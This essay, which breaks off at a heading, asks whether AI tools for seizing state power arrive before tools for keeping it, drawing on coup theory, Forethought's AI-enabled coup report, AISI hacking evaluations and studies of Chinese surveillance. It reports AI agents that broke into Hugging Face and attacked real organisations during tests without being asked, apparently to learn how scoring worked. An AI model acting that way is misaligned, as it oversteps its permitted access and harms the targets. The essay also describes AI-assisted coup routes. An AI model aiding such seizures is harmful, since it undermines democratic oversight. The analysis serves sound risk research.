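# Which AI capabilities will arrive first: those for seizing power or those for keeping it

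## What seizing and keeping power require, and what it means for a capability to arrive

AI systems that persuade, break into computers or plan might help a small group take control of a state, and systems that watch the population, run government offices or operate weapons might help the group keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI which surpasses human experts could let a handful of people, or a single person, do both, even in an established democracy. The report says many researchers and industry leaders think AI of that kind could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

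The capabilities may arrive at different times, and the order matters. A ruler who took power with AI's help but still needed soldiers, police and clerks would be in much the same position as past coup leaders. If AI could also do those people's work, the ruler would be in a position that nobody has yet held.

Seizure means gaining control of a state by illegitimate means, all at once or gradually. Entrenchment means making existing control hard to reverse. A president who came to office lawfully, or a party that has governed for decades, can entrench their control without having seized it.

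In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes power by using force or threatening it. Ghana's coup of 31 December 1981 began with very little force. Meredith and Duodu reported three weeks later, in *People power — Mark II — for Ghana*, that eight former soldiers dismissed for bad behaviour took three armoured cars and drove around a camp outside the capital calling for support. They got almost none until word spread some hours later that Jerry Rawlings, a popular former air force officer who had briefly ruled in 1979, was behind them. The barracks then joined, troops took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and the elected government collapsed without a struggle.

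In an executive coup, a sitting head of government seizes power by removing the checks on the office. On 5 April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, announced that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts, and sent a tank to the steps of Congress. Most executive coups are slower. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the Forethought report, gives Venezuela as the clearest case of a slow one in episode 46 of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI risk. In a slow coup, the leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to move powers to the presidency. At some point no check remains, though observers may disagree about when that happened.

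### How a minority of officers can win

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen coup attempts a year in the 1970s, about half of them successful, and four or five a year after 2010. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asked why some attempts succeed and others fail, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

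Singh treats a coup as a coordination game. He rejects the common views that it is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that in a coordination game each person gains by doing what the others do, so each acts on a guess about what the others will do. Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They backed the side they expected to win because they wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, adds that officers' reluctance to fight their colleagues helps explain why coups usually shed little blood.

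Singh models the choice as a battle of the sexes game. In an example with invented numbers, two commanders must each back the coup or the government. If they end up on opposite sides, they may have to fight each other, an outcome worth 0 to both. The first commander prefers the government, so he values a joint stand for it at 2 and a joint stand for the coup at 1. If he thinks his colleague will back the coup with probability *q*, backing the coup is worth *q* to him and backing the government is worth 2(1 − *q*). He joins the coup once *q* passes 2/3, although he would rather it failed. If he valued a joint stand for the government at 9 instead of 2, he would hold out until *q* passed 9/10.

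Plotters need to raise *q* in many minds at once. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. The plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. This is why plotters try to seize the radio station, and why Singh thinks they should use their airtime to claim victory and spend very little of it arguing that their cause is just. Plotters can also do this in a meeting. Davidson, retelling Singh, describes plotters who gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed, and let each commander take the others' silence as confirmation. High rank helps, because generals can call such meetings and control what their subordinates hear.

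A minority can therefore win. In Davidson's illustration, a tenth of the army storms the key buildings and frightens the senior commanders into saying nothing. Most of the remaining soldiers may prefer the old government, but none knows that the others do, and asking is dangerous. The same mechanism can defeat a stronger side. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but his supporters persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were losing their troops. The plotters became unsure that soldiers would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

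Singh's critics accept much of this but doubt how widely it applies. The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that his data start in 1950. Two earlier coup attempts conflict with Singh's claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter. During the July 1944 plot against Hitler, both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived. Once the radio announced that he had survived, nobody could believe that the whole army had changed sides. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels, but the emperor decided the outcome by ordering the army to put them down. Rabinowitz finds a similar problem in Singh's own evidence. The plotters of a 1967 attempt in Ghana controlled the messages going out, but mid-ranking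 officers loyal to the government arrested them anyway.

Turkey's failed 2016 coup is the hardest case for the view that a broadcast is enough. The rebels held a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh's answer, in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, is that plotters must also shut down the stations they are not using, because a coup "has to appear to be inevitable". Orbach in effect replies that no one can do this in a modern country with so many channels.

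Loyalty seems to affect the two commanders in two ways. It determines how much an officer would lose by switching sides, and it affects which claims about his colleagues he finds credible. Singh seems right about what plotters have to change but too confident about how easily they can change it. Even in the 1981 coup, soldiers in the barracks may have moved on hearing Rawlings's name either because he looked like a winner or because they admired him.

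If Singh is roughly right, AI could help plotters without adding soldiers to their side. Forethought imagines officers who rely on one AI system for strategic advice. A few plotters hack it, and every copy tells its user that the coup has broad support and is already over. This persuasion is narrow, since it only has to convince officers that other officers support the coup, and the belief only has to last for hours.

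### Why rulers need people afterwards

After seizing power, Rawlings still lacked a working government. The CIA's *Ghana* (1982), written four weeks after the coup, found him struggling to get prominent civilians to serve. Most soldiers were apathetic, and many officers were unhappy to see him back. Middle-class professionals wanted civilian rule by the following year, and most banks would not issue new letters of credit for imports. Rawlings still stayed in office until 2001, so a ruler can survive considerable reluctance. But Davidson cites an earlier outcome in Ghana, in which a military government met such wide discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

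Forethought notes that even dictators rely on others. They need soldiers to use armed force, officials to run the government, and workers to run the economy. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay or leak an order, and workers can strike. Much of this constraint takes effect before anyone refuses, because a ruler who expects trouble gives milder orders or first finds an ideology that supporters can rally behind.

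Refusal can also stop a seizure before it is complete. In December 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru tried to dissolve Congress, as Fujimori had done thirty years earlier. The armed forces and the police refused to back him, and Congress removed him the same day. Two cases from one country are weak evidence, but the Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* lists similar failures in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001 and Brazil in 2022, and cites political scientists who think military backing separates successful executive coups from failed ones.

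### Assistance and replacement

How rulers use AI determines whether it loosens this dependence. With assistance, AI makes people better or faster at a task, but the ruler still needs them. With replacement, AI does the task without them, so their refusal no longer matters. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson calls the step from assistance to replacement a "phase shift". He argues that a leader must keep soldiers and officials willing to work with AI while it only augments them, but need not rely on anyone else once AI and robots can do the whole job.

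Monitoring, the use of AI to watch citizens, officials or soldiers, counts as assistance as long as people act on what it finds. For example, a camera network may identify a protester, but a person still has to make the arrest.

The shift may be less abrupt than Davidson's phrase suggests, because AI that only assists officials can weaken the check they place on a ruler well before AI replaces them. If a surveillance programme needs 1,000 officials and AI cuts the number to 50, all 50 can still refuse, and each refusal does more damage. But a ruler can find 50 loyalists much more easily than 1,000, and can pay them better and watch them more closely.

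### Four stages of arrival

People who disagree about whether AI "can" do something often have different stages in mind. It helps to separate four:

1. **Shown in tests.** The system does the task under controlled conditions.
2. **Dependable against opponents.** It goes on working when people try to fool it, block it or outdo it, perhaps with AI of their own.
3. **Deployed at scale.** Armies, police forces or ministries use it widely enough to affect who holds power.
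4. **Able to run without the people it replaces.** It keeps working if those people resign, strike or refuse.

A patrol robot might reach the first stage on a test range years before an army buys it in quantity, and the army might then use it for years with human operators who could switch it off. The stages usually come in this order, but not always. For example, a government can install face recognition across a country while a determined person can still evade it.

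Replacement in the full sense needs the fourth stage, but some uses need much less. A hacking tool that works against a defended network has reached the second stage, and a plotter may need it only once. Forethought makes part of this distinction. It says that AI systems loyal to one leader, openly or in secret, threaten a state mainly after its government or army has deployed them, whereas exclusive access, in which a few people control AI much stronger than anyone else can use, is dangerous without such deployment.

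### Six capabilities and two phases

The table sets out what each capability could do in each phase. The entries describe possible uses, whatever stage today's systems have reached.

| Capability | Use in seizure | Use in entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convince officers that the coup has already won; win elections by large margins | Spread propaganda; hold supporters together; discourage resistance |
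| Hacking | Break into military communications; disable or take over automated weapons | Spy on opponents and disrupt their organising |
| Planning | Choose allies and timing; find legal loopholes | Foresee plots; divide rivals; manage supporters |
| Policing | Prosecute opponents selectively; detain key figures on the day | Watch the population; find and arrest dissenters |
| Administration | Carry out orders that officials resist; bypass agencies that check the leader | Keep taxes, services and records going through resignations and strikes |
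| Armed force | Occupy key buildings; deter loyal units | Put down protests and revolts; deter the next coup |

The first three rows fall roughly under seizure and the last three under entrenchment, and much of the argument about order starts from a similar split. But some capabilities serve both purposes. Robots that can clear a square of protesters can also surround a parliament, and Forethought treats automated armed force as a new route to a coup in its own right. Persuasion that wins a leader the election before an executive coup can also keep the public quiet after it.

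Seizing and keeping power are hardest to tell apart in executive coups, because a single step can do both. A leader who fills a constitutional court with loyalists gains power and also disables a body that could have taken it back. Policing and administration also matter early in these coups, since selective prosecutions and obedient agencies help remove checks on the leader's power.

### Dating a phase

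Seizing power and keeping it require overlapping capabilities, so estimating when each capability will arrive does not show when each phase will become possible. It is more useful to estimate when routes will become possible. A route is a particular way of seizing or entrenching power, together with the capabilities it needs and the stage each must have reached. People have long seized and entrenched power without AI, so the routes that count are those in which AI does something that a small group could not otherwise have done.

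A route opens when the last capability it needs arrives. A phase opens when its first route does. In symbols, if *t*(*c*) is the year in which capability *c* reaches the required stage, then

phase date = the minimum, over all routes, of [the maximum of *t*(*c*) over the capabilities in that route].

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two routes to seizing power. In the first, a group of officers hacks the army's communications and sends forged messages saying that the high command has joined them. They need AI that is dependable at hacking, persuasion and planning, which arrive in years 2, 3 and 6 respectively, so this route opens in year 6. In the second, a president orders automated troops to close the legislature. The only AI capability he needs is armed force that runs without soldiers, which arrives in year 10. Seizure therefore first becomes possible in year 6, through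 the forged messages.

If hacking improves faster and becomes dependable in year 1, seizure doesn't become possible any sooner, because the officers still have to wait for planning. If planning is delayed to year 12, seizure becomes possible in year 10 instead, through the automated troops. If every route to entrenchment also depends on those troops and on nothing later, entrenchment becomes possible in year 10 too, so the delay in planning alone eliminates the original four-year gap between the phases.

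Even when a route is open, somebody has to try it, and the attempt can fail. A route can also close again, because how reliably it works depends on the opponents. For example, an army can repair its communications so that forged messages no longer work.

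## The case that tools for seizing power arrive first, and the evidence from hacking

One view is that AI will help people seize power before it helps them keep it. Davidson and Forethought do not rank the two phases this way, but most of the premises for this view come from their work on individual capabilities.

Software can persuade, hack and plan without a body. Once one copy of an AI system can break into a well-run network, its owner can start as many more copies as the available computers can run, on the same day. Forethought thinks that if AI systems are as efficient as the human brain by 2030, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock. Machines that patrol streets or storm buildings spread more slowly, because somebody has to build each one. Forethought expects cheap robots too, and cites a rough estimate that the cost of running a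 humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1. But that fall depends on mass production, and robots need much more technical progress before they match people at all tasks.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson lists the capabilities in much this order: the skills of politicians and business leaders, such as persuasion and strategy, then hacking, and finally AI and robots that replace soldiers and their commanders. He calls the last capability the "most scary" and concedes that it may seem a long way off, but he expects AI to control a lot of military force surprisingly soon. His list suggests that some routes to seizing power need only the early capabilities, while a ruler who wants to do without soldiers has to wait for the last one. It doesn't show that the tools for seizing power as a whole arrive before those for keeping it, because the robots are also on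 his list of tools for seizing power.

Governments' slow adoption of technology also suggests that tools for seizing power will arrive first. A ruler who wants AI to run the tax office has to install it there, and large institutions change slowly. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, points out that the US Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. Plotters with access to a strong model don't have to wait for institutions to adopt it. Forethought notes that AI companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and that employees have versions with few safeguards. It expects companies to restrict access as the models become more dangerous, but doubts that the restrictions would stop a chief executive or a head of state who demanded an exception.

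### Working once and working every day

There is also an argument from reliability, which would hold even if robots were quick to build. Seizing power has to work once, while keeping it has to work every day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system keeps order in a capital with a success rate of 99.9% a day, that each day is independent of the others, and that a single bad day brings the regime down. The regime's chance of lasting is then

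0.999^365 ≈ 69% over one year, and 0.999^3650 ≈ 2.6% over ten years.

For a regime to have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, its defenses could fail only about once every 95 years on average. Plotters can use much less reliable tools. Around half of the coup attempts in the 1970s failed, yet officers kept making them. So if AI improved equally fast at seizing power and keeping it, it would be good enough for a coup long before a dictator could rely on it.

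The weak point is the assumption that a single failure is fatal, because a regime can usually repair a failure before anyone exploits it. If only a share *f* of failures is fatal, the chance of lasting *n* days becomes (1 − 0.001*f*)^*n*. The regime then has a 69% chance of lasting ten years if one failure in ten is fatal, and a 96% chance if one in a hundred is. Plotters usually cannot try again after a failed coup, because they are in prison or dead. A coup also takes several steps. If it takes ten and each works nine times in ten, the whole plan works only about 35% of the time.

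This reply is convincing for local failures, such as cameras going dark in one district. It is weaker for a flaw shared by every copy of a system, because the system can then fail everywhere at once. Forethought worries about such flaws in military systems designed by a single developer's AI. When the software fails, a regime can send out police officers only if it still employs them. The reliability argument therefore seems strong against a ruler who has replaced the police with AI and weak against one who uses AI to assist them.

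Hacking is a partial exception to the rule that plotters get one try. If an intrusion fails and nobody notices, the intruder can try again. An attack with a 30% chance of success has about an 83% chance of working at least once in five independent tries.

### What the hacking tests found

Researchers have measured hacking better than any other capability that plotters might use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. To find how long the tasks take skilled humans, it timed experts on over a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80%,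 at which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon would grow about 5.9-fold in a year at the newer rate, compared with about 2.8-fold at the older one. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one. AISI also found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software work in general, using results from METR, a research non-profit.

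These tasks have become too easy to measure the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI tests models on longer attacks using ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a small company network. The model starts with a foothold inside, and nobody defends the network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so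 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI rates its models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the threshold, and in September it rated the model Critical.

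An outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reserved. It reports that Astra succeeded every time in short tests of attacking networks, compared with 94% of the time for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% for evading detection, barely above the older model's 51%. That may be the most important figure in the evaluation for people plotting a coup, since they have to stay hidden until the day they act.

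On 1 December 2026 AISI published a stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The models were tested on a range that simulates a company doing sensitive research, with much better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built the range with a security firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

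GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

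Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts, and one standard protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's list of what a real attacker would still have to do, including gaining initial access and avoiding or outpacing any security team.

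AISI nonetheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. The models may well be better at breaking in than the range could show, but no defenders there were trying to throw them out. Hacking of well-secured networks has therefore reached the first stage of arrival, shown in tests, but the results don't establish whether it has reached the second, dependable against opponents.

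Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly says the result gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, because many such networks are poorly secured.

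### Break-ins outside the simulations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The following month, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. These incidents show that agents can attack live systems as well as simulated ones, but they are weaker evidence about coups because no plotter was directing the agents towards a political goal.

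People have also used AI for deliberate attacks on governments. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. The British attack, in November 2026, hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, although the investigation was still under way. Some online services went down, but payments continued as normal, and the attackers gained no power to give the department orders.

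The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. Their only advantages over ordinary attackers were speed, persistence and low cost. These attacks are enough to put hacking at the second stage against badly defended targets, but they are weak evidence about targets such as a military command network, which plotters would have to enter without alerting its guards.

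### Defenders have the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that Anthropic launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI also reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. That is some comfort, but it does not show that defenders prevented one, because the model's safeguards may have held or capable attackers may not have tried.

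Willison (2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's simple account of the contest. If an AI model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for tokens, the defender has to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A state should usually win such a contest against a handful of plotters, provided that both can buy the same model.

Exclusive access removes that condition, and public safeguards do not restore it because they mainly restrain outsiders. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An executive or official with an unrestricted version would not face these refusals.

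How long an exclusive lead would last is uncertain. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by four to six months, and he expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If that gap holds, a small group's advantage would last about four to six months after a model's release, plus however long the developer had kept the model private. Open models would help defenders who had no access before, but would also give many more attackers a capable tool.

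Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Haigh advises organisations to patch weaknesses within hours, and admits that none of his advice is new. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building an AI-powered national defence system, which may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Slow adoption of AI in ministries therefore delays entrenchment but also leaves the ministries easier to attack. Forethought recommends using powerful hacking models to harden governments and essential infrastructure before the models spread widely.

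### From breaking in to taking over

Even a reliable hacking tool would not give its owner command of an army. Forethought accepts that armies are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but says that current military systems are not autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup. It worries that once autonomous weapons have spread through the armed forces, an attacker with a large lead in hacking might disable some of them and take control of others. Controlling a fraction of the force could be enough for a coup, as it has been in the past.

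However fast AI improves at hacking, no one could seize power this way until automated weapons are widespread, and the same weapons could protect a ruler from protests and revolts. This route therefore gives little support to the claim that tools for seizing power arrive first.

As a company commander in the US military, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most military equipment is currently guarded, operated by people and not connected to the internet. Even the larger attack drones need crews to load and launch them.

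Steckler argues against the idea that AI could take over on its own initiative. Human plotters may be in a better position, because an officer who joins a plot may already command troops and have the keys to their equipment. Steckler's account shows that hacking is a poor substitute for troops, but it does not settle how much hacking could help plotters who already have troops.

Hacking could help plotters most by letting them fake the messages that other officers receive. Forethought suggests that plotters who hacked military communications could make a coup look inevitable, which Singh thinks is what plotters have to achieve. This would not require autonomous weapons, so it could become possible much sooner than a coup that does. Plotters would still need soldiers to occupy the key buildings, and persuasion and planning good enough to produce messages that experienced officers believe.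 The officers would also have to lack an easy way to check those messages. During the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, the president reached the public through a single phone, and a suspicious commander could likewise call a colleague.

Forethought imagines a different use of hacking, in which a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. He would not need to hack any weapons, and investigators might take a long time to work out who was responsible. But he would still need the army and the police to enforce the emergency. Pedro Castillo lacked that support in Peru in 2022, and a successful cyberattack would not necessarily have won it for him.

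Hacking also helps rulers keep power. A government with the strongest model could read its opponents' messages and discover plots early. Rapid progress in hacking therefore also brings closer some forms of entrenchment that don't require robots.

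## The case that tools for keeping power arrive first, and the evidence from surveillance

Governments already use software to stay in control. They read opponents' messages, police forces run face recognition on city streets, and auditors search officials' bank records for bribes. Nobody is known to have taken over a state with AI's help, so on this view AI-enabled seizure remains hypothetical while entrenchment has already begun.

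Hardly anyone argues outright that tools for keeping power will arrive first. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) come closest in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, where they call AI-enabled authoritarianism a present risk that doesn't depend on highly capable models. They do not compare it with the risk of an AI-enabled coup, so the full argument also has to draw on other work.

The case that tools for keeping power arrive first rests on a sitting ruler's existing control of the police, data and the law. The police can buy a system openly, try it on the public for years and fix whatever goes wrong, while plotters have to work in secret and can't rehearse. Governments also hold the data. In 2018 a city police department in Heilongjiang, in north-eastern China, ordered a face-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Rulers can also change the law to suit themselves. Russia's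 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and the intelligence services from its limits on storing and sharing the data.

Monitoring is also useful long before AI can replace anyone, and it doesn't have to be very reliable. If a camera network misses half the people at a protest, the police still know more than they would without it.

Before AI, secret police needed many people. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, cite an estimate that East Germany had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, a country of 10 million would need about 150,000 spies, and most dictatorships cannot recruit, train and control so many. Frantz and her co-authors argue that dictatorships no longer need that many people, because they can buy surveillance technology abroad and train a small group of officials to use it.

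### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with about three million government contracts. About 28,000 of those contracts were between public security agencies and companies that make face-recognition AI.

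They first found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation in a prefecture (the level of government below a province), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how widely values typically vary.

This makes the effect of AI on unrest hard to measure. Police buy AI where people protest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The economists used the weather to get round the problem. Rain, thunder and poor visibility affect whether people take to the streets, and the police have no influence over them. The test was whether weather that normally favours unrest had less effect in places where the police had already bought more AI. Leaving out the control variables, the equation is

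unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather)

"AI" is the stock of AI that the police had bought by the previous quarter. "Weather" is the amount of unrest predicted by local weather, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. All three variables are measured in standard deviations. In the main estimate, *b* was 0.92 and *c* was −0.23. One extra unit of protest-prone weather therefore added 0.92 units of unrest when the stock of police AI was average, and 0.69 units, a quarter less, when the stock was one standard deviation above average.

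The reduction was about half where the police had bought high-resolution cameras as well as AI. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. This suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect modern or well-run local government.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Although the weather is close to random, the purchases are not, so places with a lot of police AI may differ from others in ways the team did not measure. The team checked past unrest, police hiring and the career prospects of local leaders, and none of them explained the result. The study is good evidence that monitoring deployed at scale dampens local unrest, but much weaker evidence about whether a regime survives. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its political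 stability mainly to AI "(yet)".

They also found that repression speeds up the technology. Two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software than it otherwise would have, including products for commercial customers. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. If that holds elsewhere, rulers who buy surveillance tools help pay for the next version, and no comparable market exists for tools for staging a coup.

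### Two systems built for other purposes

Sania and her co-authors traced six such systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use: number-plate cameras in the United States, face-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, the Israeli army's Lavender targeting system, and two systems in China and Russia that bear most directly on entrenchment.

Russia's Sfera system came to the Moscow metro as part of a modernisation that lets passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had begun. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects biometric, medical, location and phone data on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. It gathers data with advanced computer vision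 but, according to investigations, uses simple rules to decide whom to detain.

The study is qualitative, relies on public sources, and covers only systems with enough documentation in English. It looks at features that enable authoritarian practices and leaves features that restrain such practices for later work. It therefore can't show how much any system strengthened a government. Sfera's 141 detentions are few for a city the size of Moscow, though they may have frightened many more people. The comparison shows that institutions still matter, since Amsterdam scrapped its welfare system after audits found bias, while the Russian and Chinese systems are expanding.

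### Exports and weak democracies

Governments that can't build such systems can import them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which 36 countries sold surveillance AI to 136. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. Strong democracies averaged 18.2 deals each and other countries 8.5, so buying the technology is not by itself a sign of dictatorship. But autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest, a pattern not found in mature democracies.

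In the autocracies and weak democracies, these purchases coincided with a wider decline in political institutions. The authors read this as part of an effort to consolidate control. They don't show that the cameras caused the decline, and a leader already set on weakening the courts might well buy cameras too.

The finding also makes it harder to argue that tools for keeping power arrive first. A president who buys surveillance technology while removing the checks on his office may be partway through an executive coup, so counting that technology only as a tool for keeping power assumes the conclusion.

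### Watching the officials

Regime insiders have historically been a greater danger to rulers than protesters have. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, point out that insiders oust most authoritarian leaders, yet research on digital repression deals mainly with the public. Frantz and her co-authors argue that mass mobilisation has become the most frequent and destabilising threat to present-day dictatorships. Even if they are right, a ruler has good reason to watch his own officials.

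China tried this with a system its developers called Zero Trust. Chen, in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built it with the Communist Party's discipline bodies. It could search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. It estimated the chance that each official was corrupt and alerted the authorities when that chance passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether a road that a village had received money for existed.

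From 2012 Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials in a trial covering 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country. Most of them kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Carothers, writing in China Leadership Monitor, reports that China punished a record 621,000 people for corruption and other disciplinary offences in 2018. One per cent of that total is about 6,200, so Zero Trust took more than six years to find somewhat more cases than an average area of the trial's size might have produced in 2018 alone.

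By 2019 several local governments had switched the system off. Its developers had kept to poor and remote places to avoid large-scale resistance from bureaucrats, but they met it anyway. A party official in Jiangxi province said that nobody wanted to hand over the data, though officials usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Others asked what law gave a computer access to the data. An official at one of the few agencies still using the system said that staff treated its results as a reference and that people always made the final decision.

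Zero Trust doesn't fully support either side. It found misconduct with the technology of the 2010s, but the officials it monitored were able to withhold data and turn it off, and they did both. Central leaders could presumably have forced them to accept the system, but seem to have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble.

They have since returned to the idea. In January 2025 Xi Jinping called for a richer set of anti-corruption tools, and The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes new guidelines that followed. That same month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state-owned assets, after AI flagged several public tenders. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) lists this among several cases the province's system helped uncover. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam,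 2025) describes a wider campaign using tools such as DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

Bribe-takers are easier to catch than plotters, because bribes tend to leave traces in bank accounts, land registers and contract awards, while a few generals talking in a garden may leave none. Still, a ruler with evidence of corruption against his officials has leverage over them, whatever they may be planning.

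### How many officers a commander must win over

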